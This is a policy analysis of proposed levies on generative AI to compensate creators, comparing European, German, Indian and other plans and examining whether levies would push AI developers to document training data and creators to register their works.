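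In return, rightsholders could no longer use Article 4 reservations to keep publicly available content out of training. Work they put behind a paywall or another access control would stay outside the scheme, and they could license it as they liked. The plan also doesn't cover retrieval-augmented generation, so a newspaper could still charge a chatbot's operator for looking up its articles. A subscription newspaper would thus keep most of its present control, far more than an illustrator who finds clients by showing pictures on an open website.

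Most of the fund would go to creators and other rightsholders through collecting societies, with a guaranteed share for authors and performers. They could not waive their claim to payment, and only a collecting society could exercise it. A fixed and "significant" share would go to libraries, archives, museums, public service media and open knowledge projects.

This second share comes from an earlier white paper, *Beyond AI and copyright* (Keller, 2025), which focused more on sustaining public sources of information than on the rights of individual creators. NEMO's *Whitepaper highlights the public value in AI* brought the idea to the attention of museums, which would be among the beneficiaries. There is a good argument for funding archives, since a model may learn a great deal from a digitised archive whose authors died a century ago. But this would leave less money for living writers.

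Research would be exempt, as would developing a model and releasing it under an open-source licence. A company that then sold access to the open model would owe the levy. At an assumed rate of 5 per cent, a hosting firm that earned €10 million a year in the EU by running an open model for customers would owe €500,000, even though it had trained nothing. A bank that ran the same model on its own computers would not be buying access, so there might be no revenue to charge. If so, large customers would have a reason to run models themselves. Open Future lists the exact treatment of open models as unsettled.

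The size of the shares is also undecided, and the published summary gives no figure for the rate. Nor is the unit of use settled for the plan's "deemed model access", which presumably covers companies that build a model into their own products and never sell access separately. For example, if a search engine gives AI answers away and earns its money from advertising, someone has to put a value on each answer.

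Open Future consulted the AI developers Mistral and Black Forest Labs, among others, but takes sole responsibility for the plan. Both companies would benefit if they could train without checking for opt-outs.

### Charging for what models produce

An output levy makes the provider pay when its system generates text, pictures or music. Senftleben (2026) develops the idea furthest in *Wege zur KI-Grundvergütung für Kreative*. He models it on the EU law that makes radio stations pay performers and record producers for playing commercial recordings. Providers of generative AI, and possibly their users, would likewise pay a collecting society for literary and artistic output.

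To decide which output counts, he asks whether it would be original enough for copyright if a person had made it. A generated poem would probably pass, but a list of opening hours would not. A society could not examine billions of outputs one at a time, so in practice it would need a general tariff for each kind of service. The test might also cover generated code, which its supporters may not intend, because EU law protects computer programs as literary works.

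The levy would not make infringement legal. If a system reproduced recognisable parts of a novel, the novelist could still sue. It would apply to output that borrows only general ideas and styles, which copyright leaves free for anyone to use. Senftleben therefore needs another reason why anyone should pay, and he offers three:

- Living authors and performers look after and extend a common stock of artistic forms, so as a community they may ask for payment when a machine exploits it.
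- Every prompt activates numbers in the model that training derived from human works. Legislators could create a right to be paid for that activation, without any power to forbid it.
- AI output may displace human work so heavily that free training unreasonably harms authors' legitimate interests, which the Berne Convention's test forbids. Payment can reduce the harm to an acceptable level, as Germany's Federal Court of Justice accepted in a 1999 case about a service that sent out copies of articles.

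These justifications lead to different funds. Under the first, an author could receive money even if no developer had copied their work, while heirs and publishers would have only a weak claim. The second ties payment to works that a developer used. The third is a promising defence of a levy in court, but it offers little guidance on how to divide the money.

Legislators could add an output levy to a duty to license training, so that developers would pay twice, or make the levy the only payment and allow all training without a licence. Senftleben proposes a compromise in which every member of a collecting society would receive a basic payment unless they gave it up by a declaration to the society. Members who did so could sell individual licences or keep their works out of training altogether.

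### The German position

The German government appears to have chosen something close to this compromise in its November 2026 submission to the European Commission, which it had not published by 28 November. Schwarzkopp (2026), in *Bundesregierung will Suno & Co für generierte Musik zur Kasse bitten*, and Cornelißen report the same terms, both relying on the news agency dpa.

Providers would pay when their systems generate content that competes with human work, and the money would go through collecting societies. Only rightsholders who make their works available for training free of charge would get a share. Those who object could still negotiate their own licences, as Warner Music has done with Suno and Universal Music with Udio. Germany also wants objections to be easier to make and check.

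"Free of charge" is slightly confusing, because a composer who takes part would charge nothing for the training but would earn money later from the generated songs. A composer who objects and finds no buyer would earn nothing from either. Universal could realistically object and find a buyer, but most musicians would get no payment outside the common fund.

Who a scheme covers depends greatly on how it treats people who take no action. In Senftleben's version, members of a collecting society are included unless they opt out. The German terms, as reported, require people to release their works but leave unclear whether failing to object counts as a release. If it doesn't, the fund could exclude most of the people whose work is on the web, many of whom have never heard of a collecting society.

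No rate has emerged, and it is unclear what counts as competing content or how a levy would apply to open models. Cornelißen points out that an advertising text or a picture easily qualifies as competing content, whereas code or a list of software tests may not. If the provider of a service pays, a company hosting an open model would seem to owe the levy, but when someone generates pictures on a home computer, there is no provider to charge.

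German collecting societies had promoted an output payment for about a year before Hubig's speech. Robert Staats, a managing director of VG WORT, argued in November 2025 that authors should share in the proceeds even when nothing in the output points to their work, though he stressed this was his personal view. GEMA told a parliamentary committee in February 2026 that any payment model must include output. Cornelißen notes that the societies would manage a potentially large new source of income and deduct their costs from it.

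Initiative Urheberrecht, an alliance of German authors' organisations, wants more than the government does. It asks for training to require permission as a rule, with developers paying once for that permission and again for the output.

### Percentages of revenue

A levy can be based on revenue whatever event triggers it. Earlier in 2026, the French AI developer Mistral called for a European content levy based on the revenue of companies that supply AI models. A young company with low sales would pay very little, and Mistral would gain legal certainty about its training data in return.

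India's Department for Promotion of Industry and Internal Trade suggested a similar arrangement in a working paper released for consultation in December 2025. AI developers would get a mandatory licence to train on works to which they had lawful access, and rightsholders could not refuse. Once developers commercialised a system, they would pay a share of revenue to a single collecting body, at a rate set by a government-appointed committee. Bot Populi's *Who pays for the commons* welcomes the decision to charge after training but criticises the working paper for remaining tied to copyright. The Indian plan has no equivalent to Open Future's share for archives and open projects.

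Axel Voss, a German member of the European Parliament, suggested a levy of 5 to 7 per cent of global turnover. The amount due would depend heavily on which turnover is counted. For example, a technology group might have a turnover of €300 billion, including €3 billion from AI models, of which €1 billion comes from the EU. A 5 per cent levy would come to €50 million on its EU model revenue, €150 million on all its model revenue, or €15 billion on the whole group's turnover, which is five times its revenue from AI models.

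A levy can also be charged on output instead of revenue. If a service gave away ten billion generated images, a tariff of a tenth of a cent per image would cost it €10 million, while a percentage of revenue would cost it nothing. A charge per image is harder to avoid by giving the product away or bundling it with others, but it takes a much larger share of revenue from cheap services than from expensive ones.

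*Creative Sovereignty as National Security* (2026), a University of Southampton proposal, would let companies train and sell models in Britain only if they made compulsory payments, submitted to audits and met conditions for market access. It calls this approach "structured permission". The levy would fund the creative industries and the work of keeping the whole system lawful and auditable. In Australia, the government ruled out a text and data mining exception in October 2025. It asked an advisory group to compare a paid collective licensing framework with voluntary licensing.

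The main plans compare as follows.

| Plan | Base | Rate | Recipients | Can a rightsholder refuse? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Open Future | EU revenue from model access | No figure | Creators and other rightsholders, plus archives, public media and open projects | Only by restricting access |
| German government | Generated content that competes with human work | No figure | Rightsholders who release works for training | Yes, but without a share |
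| Senftleben's compromise | Literary and artistic output | Tariff to be set | Members of collecting societies | Yes, by giving up the basic payment |
| Indian working paper | Revenue from commercial AI systems | A committee would set it | Rightsholders | No |
| Voss | Global turnover | 5 to 7% | Rightsholders | Not settled by the rate |

### The European Parliament's objection, and the next steps

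Voss also drafted the European Parliament's *Report on copyright and generative artificial intelligence* (2026), but the Parliament did not adopt his percentage. In the resolution that followed on 10 March 2026, it opposed any framework that gives AI providers a global licence for training in exchange for a flat-rate payment. It wants good-faith negotiations to determine the value of works, and rightsholders to remain free to refuse.

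Instead, the Parliament asked the Commission to help set up voluntary collective licences for each sector. It also asked the Commission to look for a way to pay rightsholders immediately for past uses, for which no licensing market could yet develop. It proposed presuming that a developer has used protected works if the developer fails to disclose its sources properly. It also wanted the Commission to consider compensation from AI companies that demonstrably divert readers and revenue from the press.

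Open Future's plan conflicts with this resolution because it would end rights reservations for publicly available content and replace individual bargaining with a percentage levy. Germany's plan is easier to reconcile with it, since rightsholders could still refuse and negotiate. The resolution isn't binding, but the Parliament would have to approve any new copyright law. Contrary to the resolution, Peukert's study for the Parliament found that a statutory licence, with a regulator setting the rate, did best in most versions of its economic model.

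The Commission's consultation on copyright closed on 3 November 2026, according to forschungsdaten.info's *Europäische Kommission* (2026). On 20 November, Germany and 14 other member states, including France, Poland and Spain, pressed the Commission to propose a law soon, as Hesse (2026) reports in *KI und Urheberrecht*. This doesn't mean that all 15 support the German levy. The Commission has not published a draft. Its work programme schedules a legislative package for the second quarter of 2027 that also affects copyright, and negotiations with the Parliament and the member states would follow.

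### What a levy might pay each author

Suppose AI providers earn €1 billion a year in the EU from supplying models, and the levy is 5 per cent.

1. The charge raises €50 million.
2. Administration takes 10 per cent, the running cost that Peukert assumed, which leaves €45 million.
3. Archives and open projects receive 20 per cent of that, or €9 million, which leaves €36 million.
4. Divided equally among 500,000 authors, this comes to €72 each.

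All the figures are assumptions, and the result is very sensitive to some of them.

| Change to the example | Payment per author |
|---|---|
| No change | €72 |
| Rate of 1% | €14.40 |
| Rate of 7% | €100.80 |
| No share for archives and open projects | €90 |
| Five million authors | €7.20 |
| Revenue of €10 billion | €720 |

The number of authors is probably the least realistic assumption. VG WORT paid more than 140,000 recipients in 2025, and GEMA has more than 100,000 members, so these two German societies could account for nearly half of the 500,000. The EU has 26 other countries, and photographers, bloggers and programmers would have claims too. But revenue could easily be many times higher than €1 billion. A 5 per cent levy would need revenue of about €15 billion to pay 500,000 recipients VG WORT's average of about €1,100 each.

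The example also assumes an equal split. Dividing the money by sales or popularity would leave the typical author with much less than €72.

### Whether anyone could run it

Pamela Samuelson, a copyright professor at Berkeley, has long doubted that collective licensing of training data is workable. In remarks quoted in RightsTech's *Copyright and AI* (2024), she called it an understandable compromise that Congress would have to create, but said her greatest doubts were about feasibility. She argued that earlier schemes covered particular kinds of works and uses that exploited the works' expression, whereas training data includes every kind of work and training, in her view, doesn't exploit their expression. Her *Generative AI* (2025) compares AI with photocopying, home taping and mass digitisation, then returns to the prospects for such licences.

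The first part of her argument fits the American experience better than the European one. The American home-recording fund covered only music, whereas German device levies cover music, film, text and pictures. But ZPÜ distributes the German levies to societies with established memberships. A fund for the web would owe money to millions of people who belong to no society, and Europe has never run a levy of that kind.

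Senftleben replies that collecting societies have experience solving complicated distribution problems, and that a big publisher or record company faces much the same problem when it sells its catalogue to an AI developer and has to divide the fee among its authors. This only partly answers the objection, because a publisher has contracts with its authors and knows where to send the money, while the owner of an anonymous recipe website may be untraceable. Matthew Sag, an American law professor, argues that collective compensation cannot work at internet scale at all. That seems right for exact payments to individuals, but rough payments to groups need far less information.

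Gervais and Finlay (2026), in *Collective Management*, defend collective licensing on more general grounds. They argue that individual bargaining suits creators badly, because creators can't realistically stop others from using a work once it is public, and most want people to use it anyway. The Copyright Clearance Center, which hosts the paper, sells collective licences and so has an interest in the argument. The argument is still stronger for AI than for photocopying, since a single developer may copy billions of pages.

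Samuelson's point about expression is harder to answer, because if training takes nothing that copyright protects, a levy can't simply be compensation for copying. Senftleben's theories are attempts to find another basis for it. General taxation would be a third possibility, and Senftleben cites a 2026 article by Samuelson in the debate about it. A government could impose a tax without a theory of what was copied, but it could also cut the creators' money in any budget, as Finland's did.

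### Losing the power to refuse

The strongest resistance to a fund comes from some rightsholders. Stephens (2026), in *Litigation vs. Licensing for AI Training*, compares a government fund to compensating farmers for stolen crops at a price the state has chosen. He considers the threat of a lawsuit essential because it gives AI companies a reason to buy licences. Wolters Kluwer notes that if the law requires owners to act through a collecting society, the society can still refuse a developer, but under a statutory licence nobody can.

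Lawsuits work well for some copyright owners, although the Anthropic settlement was over pirated copies, not training itself. A novelist with one book and no lawyer gains little from a right to sue. Peukert's model also suggests that licensing markets alone would leave developers with too little data. People who object to AI on principle and would refuse any sum could accept only a plan that lets owners opt out, which favours the German and Senftleben proposals over those from Open Future and India.

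Letting owners leave the fund makes the levy harder to set, however. Suppose the owners of half the most valuable music leave and sell their own licences. If the levy stays the same, developers pay for that music twice, and the remaining members share money collected partly for other people's songs. If the levy falls with each departure, someone must calculate how much the departing catalogue was worth. The German terms, as reported, don't resolve this.

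### Costs for users

Cornelißen expects providers to pass an output levy on to customers through higher prices. The German government warns that new rules could make foundation models more expensive or limit their availability. If a provider passed on a 5 per cent levy in full, a €20 subscription would cost about €21.

Economic theory suggests that the type of charge matters. If serving another customer cost nothing, the price that maximised revenue would also maximise what was left after a 5 per cent levy, so the provider would have no reason to raise it. Each answer uses computing power, though, so providers would probably pass on part of the levy. A fixed charge per output adds directly to the cost of every answer, and free services would be the first to limit use. The evidence from device levies is too mixed to settle the matter, but it suggests that small percentage levies are hard to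 detect in shop prices. A few per cent also seems modest for a product whose makers depend on human writing. The greater risk is that some smaller providers decide the paperwork isn't worth it and stay out of Europe.

### Authors or publishers

Elena Izyumenko of the University of Amsterdam argues in a paper of 16 October 2026 that a levy can raise money and still do little for the people who wrote the works (discussed in Rijo, 2026, *AI licensing fees may bypass creators, University of Amsterdam paper argues*). Politicians often defend payment for AI training as a human right of creators, and the Parliament's March resolution used similar language. But the International Covenant on Economic, Social and Cultural Rights protects the interests of a work's author, while copyright often belongs to a publisher, record label or film studio. Strengthening copyright may therefore enrich those companies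 without raising the author's income.

Licensing has the same weakness. Drexl (2025), of the Max Planck Institute for Innovation and Competition, warns that exclusive rights alone don't secure fair pay for creators, and that publishers and other copyright industries increasingly use AI themselves. Senftleben points out that an author who sold all rights for a single fee may have no contractual claim to a share of an AI deal. Where a contract does promise royalties on licences, the publisher might call the deal a data supply agreement and argue that no royalty is due. Authors have statutory claims to fair pay, but many don't use them because they fear producers will stop hiring them.

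A levy can avoid some of this by paying authors through a collecting society under a claim they can't waive. Senftleben sees a second advantage in his compromise, because authors who know the basic payment can judge whether their publisher's private deal has left them better or worse off.

Izyumenko also examines such remedies and finds a weakness in both a general cultural levy and a legal right to payment for each creator. One likely weakness of the levy is that it can support the arts without paying the people whose works a developer used. An individual right avoids that, but the payments may be tiny. Publishers will also press for a share of either. In the example above, a one-third share for publishers would reduce each author's payment from €72 to €48.

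## Whether a levy would make AI developers document their data

Whether a levy would make AI developers document their data depends mostly on the rules that come with it. Several of the leading plans charge a percentage of revenue, and calculating that doesn't require examining the training data. A fund can use surveys to divide the money among music, news and books, but it can pay for actual use only if developers record what they trained on and hand over the records.

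### What a developer gains by hiding a source

The calculations below are reasoning, not measurement. They assume that a developer simply does whatever costs it least.

Under a 5 per cent levy on revenue, a developer with revenue of €1 billion owes €50 million whether it trained on a million novels or none, so it gains nothing from the levy by hiding or recording its sources. But records cost money to keep and can help an author win a lawsuit. A developer with nothing else to consider would therefore keep only the records its own engineers need.

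A fee for each reported work creates a reason to lie. Let f be the fee, p the probability that an audit uncovers a work the developer left out, and F the penalty for leaving it out. Hiding the work saves f and costs pF on average, so it pays when

f > pF

Suppose the fee for reporting a work is €3 and the penalty for hiding it is €200. If the chance of being penalised is 1 per cent, the expected penalty is €2, which is less than the fee, so the developer hides the work. If the chance is 2 per cent, the expected penalty is €4 and the developer reports it. The break-even point is 1.5 per cent.

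The chance of catching a particular omission is much lower than the chance of an audit. If auditors visit one developer in ten and find one in ten of the works that developer omitted, the chance is only 1 per cent. Omissions are harder to find if the developer never kept a log or deleted it. A fee per work could therefore lead to worse records than a flat levy, unless the law also penalises missing logs.

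A developer can also remove a work from its corpus. At €3 each, ten billion documents would cost €30 billion, so under strict audits developers would remove most web pages.

A discount for audited records avoids these problems. Developers gain from keeping records if the discount saves them more than the records cost. A discount of one percentage point would save €10 million for a developer with revenue of €1 billion, or a tenth of a cent per document if it used ten billion documents. A start-up with revenue of €2 million would save only €20,000, which may not cover the auditor's bill. The fund would also lose a fifth of its income if every developer paid 4 per cent instead of 5. Legislators could avoid this loss by setting the ordinary rate at 6 per cent and charging developers with audited records 5 per cent.

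Developers also keep their data sources secret because they fear lawsuits. The Anthropic settlement, at about $3,000 a book, shows how much a developer can owe when authors discover where it got its data. If paying the levy released a developer from copyright claims over training, keeping a list of sources would be much less risky, but the release alone would not give the developer a reason to write one. And if the release excluded pirated copies, as it probably should, developers would still want to conceal those.

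### Reports of use in American digital radio

American digital radio provides a test of this reasoning that device levies can't, because under a levy manufacturers report how many devices they sell and nobody reports the copies. Internet, satellite and cable music services in the US can play commercially released recordings under a statutory licence. They pay a collecting society called SoundExchange and must send it reports that list the recordings they played.

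SoundExchange received $903 million in statutory royalties for 2025 (SoundExchange 2026). It divides each service's money according to that service's own reports of what it played. If a service's payments come to $100 after costs and it played 10,000 recordings equally often, each recording earns one cent.

What a service owes doesn't depend on which songs it plays. Commercial webcasters generally pay the same rate for every performance, and satellite radio pays a share of revenue. As with a flat AI levy, a service therefore gains nothing by naming either the right songs or the wrong ones.

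Most of the royalties paid to SoundExchange arrive with usable reports. In a letter to the Copyright Royalty Judges, who set the rates and reporting rules, SoundExchange (2018) said it was holding about $24 million from 2010 to 2016 because reports were missing or unusable. It gave no overall compliance rate and said only that the affected share of payments was small. The $24 million averages $3.4 million a year, which would be just over 1 per cent of royalties even if annual royalties were then only a third of their 2025 level. The share of services that failed to report could be much higher, because a few large services pay most of the royalties.

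Small services often avoid reporting when they can. In 2013, educational webcasters with few listeners could pay $100 instead of sending reports. According to SoundExchange, 97 per cent of all non-commercial educational webcasters did so. Student stations evidently find logging a year of music a greater burden than paying $100. Since a rule change in 2016, some webcasters that pay only the minimum fee have been able to report two weeks in each quarter instead of the whole year.

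The remaining gaps arose because some services never kept their playlists, threw them away, refused to send them or went out of business. The direct penalties were also weak. SoundExchange charges most services 1.5 per cent a month for late payments and late statements of account. It wanted a late fee for reports of use as well, but two broadcasters' organisations, NAB and RMLC, argued that it had failed to justify one, and in 2018 it was still asking. In principle, a service that breaks the reporting rules also risks losing the protection of the licence, which is a much bigger threat. That threat and software that logs songs anyway probably both contribute to the high reporting rate.

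When reports never arrive, SoundExchange needs permission to use substitute data. In 2004 the Copyright Office let it divide money from 1998 to 2004 according to the playlists of established subscription services. In 2011 the judges approved a substitute for 2004 to 2009. SoundExchange asked for permanent permission in 2013, when it was holding $13 million, and had received no decision five years later. Substitute data let SoundExchange pay out the money, but musicians played only on student stations will probably get less if the data come from larger services.

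Even a complete report of which works were used doesn't identify their owners. The Mechanical Licensing Collective (MLC), which pays American songwriters and music publishers for streaming, received $397 million in 2021 for past uses that streaming services hadn't matched to owners. According to its *December 2025 Member Updates* (2025), the MLC has since matched and paid out nearly $229 million of that, or 58 per cent.

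Like the larger radio services, AI developers can keep logs automatically. The American experience suggests that a flat charge combined with a legal duty to report can produce good records, even though the charge alone gives no reason to keep them. The comparison has limits, because anyone can hear what a radio station plays, whereas a training corpus is hidden. A licensed station also doesn't risk a lawsuit by naming a song, while an AI developer might by naming a work it trained on.

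### What AI developers disclose now

Since August 2025, the EU's AI Act has required providers of new general-purpose models to publish a summary of their training content. The European Commission's *Explanatory Notice and Template for the Public Summary of Training Content* (2025) sets out the minimum that summary must contain. A provider must list the large public datasets it used and the domains it scraped most heavily, describe its private datasets, name its crawlers and say when they collected data.

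The template requires less detail than a report of use would. Slaughter and May's *Just in time EU AI Office publishes template*, a law firm's note, notes that providers can say less about licensed data, which is reasonable because the owners already know about the use. Open Future's *5 + 3 + 3 = 0 transparency* criticizes the template for accepting broad ranges instead of exact figures for dataset size and make-up. A collecting society could use a good domain list to estimate how much of a corpus came from news sites or encyclopedias, but not to work out payments to individual authors.

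The timetable provided a rough test of whether penalties matter. The AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these models, could not enforce the duty during its first year. In March 2026, *How Big AI Developers are Skirting a Mandate for Training Data Transparency*, an article on Tech Policy Press, reported that there were no summaries from leading developers to assess. Enforcement began on 2 August. Five days later, *Enforcement day is here! 39 public summaries assessed, 20 still missing* (2026), from the AI Accountability Lab (AIAL) at Trinity College Dublin, counted 39 summaries.

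*The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (Stan, 2026) puts the maximum fine at 3 per cent of global turnover or €15 million. For a company with a turnover of €10 billion, 3 per cent is €300 million. Even a 5 per cent chance of that fine has an expected cost of €15 million, far more than the cost of filling in a form.

Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* reports that the AI Office sent its first formal requests on 24 August. Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité* reports that the EU asked more than 30 companies how they comply with copyright rules. The companies included developers that had published no summary.

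AIAL's *GPAI Training Transparency*, a running tally that now covers models as recent as Claude Opus 5.5, lists 80 summaries. In early August, MiniMax was the only Chinese developer for which AIAL had found one, but the list now includes ByteDance, Tencent and DeepSeek. This is fairly good evidence that penalties got companies to publish when a duty without penalties had not, though some may have been planning to publish anyway. AIAL also lists 46 models that seem to need a summary and lack one, up from 20 in August. Missing summaries have grown about as fast as published ones, perhaps partly because AIAL planned to count more models separately.

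AIAL grades the summaries from A+ to F for transparency and usefulness, using a method from *Quality Assessment of Public Summary of Training Content for GPAI models* (Blankvoort, Pandit and Gahntz, 2026). The table shows the range of grades for all the graded models of selected developers.

| Developer | Transparency | Usefulness |
|---|---|---|
| Pleias | A to A+ | A+ |
| Swiss AI Initiative (Apertus) | B+ to A | A+ |
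| Bria AI | B+ | A+ |
| Adobe | C+ | B+ |
| Google | C+ | C |
| Mistral | C | C |
| OpenAI | C+ | D+ |
| Anthropic | C to C+ | D+ |
| Meta | C | D+ |
| DeepSeek | D+ | D+ |

Of the 64 summaries graded so far, 15 received a B or better for transparency, and 27 received a D+ or worse for usefulness. In August, AIAL found that no provider had named the websites it crawled, although the template requires this. Most providers said they used Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages, but didn't say which of its dated versions, so a rightsholder can't check whether a page was included. Some companies wrote that they "may" filter illegal content, without saying whether they did. OpenAI published a summary for GPT-5.6 Luna but not for GPT-5.6 Sol.

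The best transparency grades went mostly to developers with little to fear from disclosure. Pleias uses public-domain and openly licensed text, Bria licenses its images, and the makers of Apertus respected opt-outs. This fits the idea that legal risk encourages secrecy. But openness is also a selling point for small developers, and Adobe got only a C+ even though it relies heavily on licensed images for Firefly. Removing the legal risk would probably help but not be enough on its own.

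Stanford's Foundation Model Transparency Index covers much more than training data. Its average score fell from 58 out of 100 in 2024 to about 40 in 2025, although what it measured had also changed.

California has had its own disclosure law since January 2026. Developers that offer generative AI there must post a high-level summary of their training datasets, including their sources or owners, whether they contain copyrighted material, and whether the developer bought or licensed them. The law does not require a list of works and sets no penalty of its own. The AI company xAI sued to block it in December 2025, arguing among other things that it would force companies to give away trade secrets.

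None of this tells authors what happened to their work. *Governing Copyright Responsibly in the Era of Generative AI* (Kochetkov, 2026) coded 40 laws, court decisions and policy documents, mainly from the EU and the United States, and found none that creates a general duty owed to authors to acknowledge the use of their works in training. Kochetkov thinks the EU summary suits regulators better than the people who would have to act on it. *The Limits of AI Data Transparency Policy* (2026) compares data transparency rules to nutrition labels and argues that the people who design the rules have paid too little attention to research on which disclosures work. A collecting society would have more time and expertise than a single novelist to read a summary, but it would also need details that most summaries omit.

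### Presuming that works were used

Under ordinary rules of evidence, an author who sues a developer usually has to prove that the developer used the work, so poor records protect the developer. The European Parliament (2026) wants to shift this burden of proof to providers that don't fully meet their disclosure duties. A court would presume that such a provider had used the author's work unless the provider proved otherwise, and a provider that lost would also pay the author's reasonable legal costs. Parliament has also asked for an itemised list of every protected work used in training, with a trusted intermediary such as the EU's intellectual property office to notify rightsholders. The resolution passed by 460 votes to 71, with 88 abstentions (Lacourt, 2026, *European Parliament resolution on copyright and generative AI*).

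The presumption would make logs valuable to the developer, since a complete log is the easiest way to prove that a particular novel was never in the corpus. It would also raise p in the formula above. Suppose authors can now prove one hidden use in a hundred. If the presumption applied and one author in twenty sued, a developer without records could be held liable for one hidden use in twenty. At €200 a work, the expected cost per hidden use would rise from €2 to €10, well above the €3 fee.

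As drafted, the presumption is too broad to work well as an incentive. To provide a full list, a developer would have to know which of its billions of documents are under copyright, which few developers could do. A careful developer would therefore face nearly the same presumption as a careless one and gain little from its care. A better rule would apply the presumption only to developers that failed to keep a basic log of addresses, dates and checksums.

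The presumption would also do nothing for record-keeping if paying a levy ended every claim over training, because authors would have nothing left to sue for. Legislators could avoid this by ending claims only against developers with audited records. The American radio licence works in a similar way, since it protects only services that meet its conditions.

In its reply to the resolution, the European Commission did not commit to the presumption but promised to explore other ways to help rightsholders get the information they need. It also recommends that providers answer owners' questions about specific internet domains, but this is voluntary.

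### Tax credits for disclosure

The idea of a discount for good records also appears in research on taxation. In *Taxing Artificial Intelligence*, Faivre and Cen (2026) argue that a tax on profits from generative AI could raise money for redistribution but might do little to change how companies handle data, because it doesn't target data practices. They expect exemptions for companies that join compensation schemes to affect behaviour more directly, and they list credits for disclosing training sources as another option, without comparing the two. Their analysis is conceptual and doesn't measure how companies respond, but their reasoning about a profit tax applies equally to a flat levy on revenue.

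Faivre and Cen also show that a credit can easily reward the wrong thing. A credit based on the amount a company pays creators gives it a reason to sign a few large licensing deals, while one based on the number of creators it pays gives it a reason to make many small payments. Another of their options, a tax on the number of non-synthetic training samples, would encourage developers to replace human writing with machine-generated text or mislabel it as machine-generated.

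They warn that exemptions invite gaming and that well-funded companies may lobby for weak reporting standards. For example, a discount for publishing a summary would have rewarded the 27 EU summaries graded D+ or worse for usefulness. A discount should therefore depend on whether an auditor can verify the log.

For such an audit, the auditor could check a random sample of 300 documents from the stored corpus against the log. If 1 per cent of the corpus were missing from the log, the auditor would find at least one gap about 95 per cent of the time. The main weakness is that the developer could remove unlogged documents from the corpus before showing it to the auditor, so the auditor would also have to compare the corpus with records from the training run, such as checksums and the amount of text processed.

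### Trade secrets and cost

Developers object that a list of sources would help their competitors. The objection has some merit, because choosing and combining data takes skill and money. In a resolution, the European Parliament replies that merely naming other people's content doesn't reveal a trade secret, but it also asks the Commission to protect trade secrets when requiring crawling records. A bare list of sources is probably less sensitive than the filters a developer applied or the weight it gave each source, and a fund needs only some of that information.

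The records also don't have to be public. American radio services send their reports to SoundExchange, and the radio industry groups NAB and RMLC opposed a request to let artists see them. A collecting society for AI could likewise keep the full list confidential and tell members only about their own works. Developers would still have to trust the society to prevent leaks, and authors would have to trust its calculations.

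*Creative Sovereignty as National Security* suggests that developers report only totals for broad categories, such as licensed datasets, crawled pages, publishers' archives, users' contributions and openly licensed material. An independent body, separate from the one that distributes the levy, would check the figures and the controls behind them. The totals would reveal much less to competitors and could help set different groups' shares of the levy, but they would not show whether a particular author's work was in the corpus.

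Basic records take little storage. An address, a date and a checksum for each document take up perhaps 200 bytes, so a log of ten billion documents would fill about two terabytes, which fits on one ordinary hard disk. Tech Policy Press argues that well-funded AI labs should be able to produce a proper summary, and the high grades of much smaller developers support this.

The expensive work is identifying owners and tracing documents through datasets that other people assembled. If developers supplied a clear address for each item, they could leave the search for owners to the collecting society, as radio services do. For models already on the market, some of the original records may no longer exist, and a fund would have to use a substitute for them when dividing the money collected for those models.

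Small developers need a simpler reporting duty, but letting them pay a token fee instead would probably end their reporting, as it nearly did among educational webcasters. It would be better to let them report on a random sample of their data. If a start-up reported on 100,000 randomly chosen documents, a group that supplied 1 per cent of the corpus would appear about 1,000 times, and the typical error in its estimated share would be about 3 per cent of that share. That is accurate enough to divide money between news and fiction, although the sample would miss nearly every individual author.

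## Whether payment makes creators register and label their works

Creators and publishers have to supply most of the information a fund needs to decide whom to pay, because a log of what a developer copied doesn't contain it. They have little reason to do so unless it earns them money. Two schemes that pay only for registered works, one for German web texts and one for American music streaming, give some idea of how many would take part.

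### Germany's counting pixels

VG WORT uses part of its device-levy income to pay for texts that people copy from the internet. Payment usually depends on a counting pixel, a tiny image whose code is unique to one text. VG WORT's leaflet for authors, *METIS für Urheber*, explains the process.

1. Tagging. The author or publisher orders a code from VG WORT and inserts it into the source code of the web page.
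2. Counting. When someone opens the page, the browser loads the image from a server, which adds one visit. The text must have at least 1,800 characters, unless it is a poem, and normally needs 1,500 visits in a calendar year.
3. Reporting. The author signs a contract with VG WORT and reports the text through an online portal. A publisher can do this for authors who have given it their VG WORT number.
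4. Payment. Texts that reach the minimum earn a basic rate, which VG WORT's *Ausschüttung im September 2026 für 2025* (2026) puts at €17.93, down from €19.73 a year earlier.

Once a text has the required number of visits, further visits add little to its payment. Under VG WORT's distribution plan, the *Verteilungsplan* (2026), a text with 15 times the required visits earns 20 per cent extra, and one with 150 times earns 40 per cent extra. At the 2026 rate, a text with 225,000 visits would earn €25.10.

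The scheme has grown considerably, as VG WORT's *Geschäftsbericht 2020* and VG WORT's *Geschäftsbericht 2024* show when set beside the latest annual report.

| Year | Texts with a pixel | Authors paid | Publishers paid | Paid to authors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2020 | 24.2 million | 26,381 | 143 | €31.4 million |
| 2024 | 35.9 million | 48,403 | 339 | €43.4 million |
| 2025 | 38.9 million | 47,713 | 368 | €39.3 million |

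(The 2024 report dates its count of texts to 2023, probably by mistake. The authors include some who received a smaller payment without a pixel.)

Authors almost certainly tag their texts mainly for the money, since the pixel does little else for them. Publishers also had more reason to take part after German law restored their share of the payments in 2021. Their income from web texts rose from €0.6 million in 2020 to €9.9 million in 2025. The growth of online publishing probably explains part of the increase in tagged texts, and nobody has measured how many texts would be tagged without the payments.

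Most tagged texts earn nothing. VG WORT counted 37.4 billion visits in 2025, an average of about 960 per text, which is well below the minimum for payment. At €19.73 per text, the €49.1 million that authors and publishers received that year would cover about 2.5 million texts, or roughly one in 15 tagged texts. Publishers presumably tag whole websites automatically because they can't predict which articles will qualify. This is good for provenance, because a modest payment has led to labels on far more works than it pays for.

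The average payment to authors fell from about €1,190 in 2020 to €823 in 2025, because the number of authors paid rose by 81 per cent while the money for them rose by only 25 per cent. If an AI levy raised a fixed sum, each new registration would likewise reduce everyone else's payment.

### Who goes without a pixel

Journalists usually can't tag their own articles with pixels because the publisher controls the website, and some publishers don't use them. In September 2026, VG WORT made its final special payment to authors on untagged sites. It paid €8.50 per report, less than half the basic rate for a tagged text.

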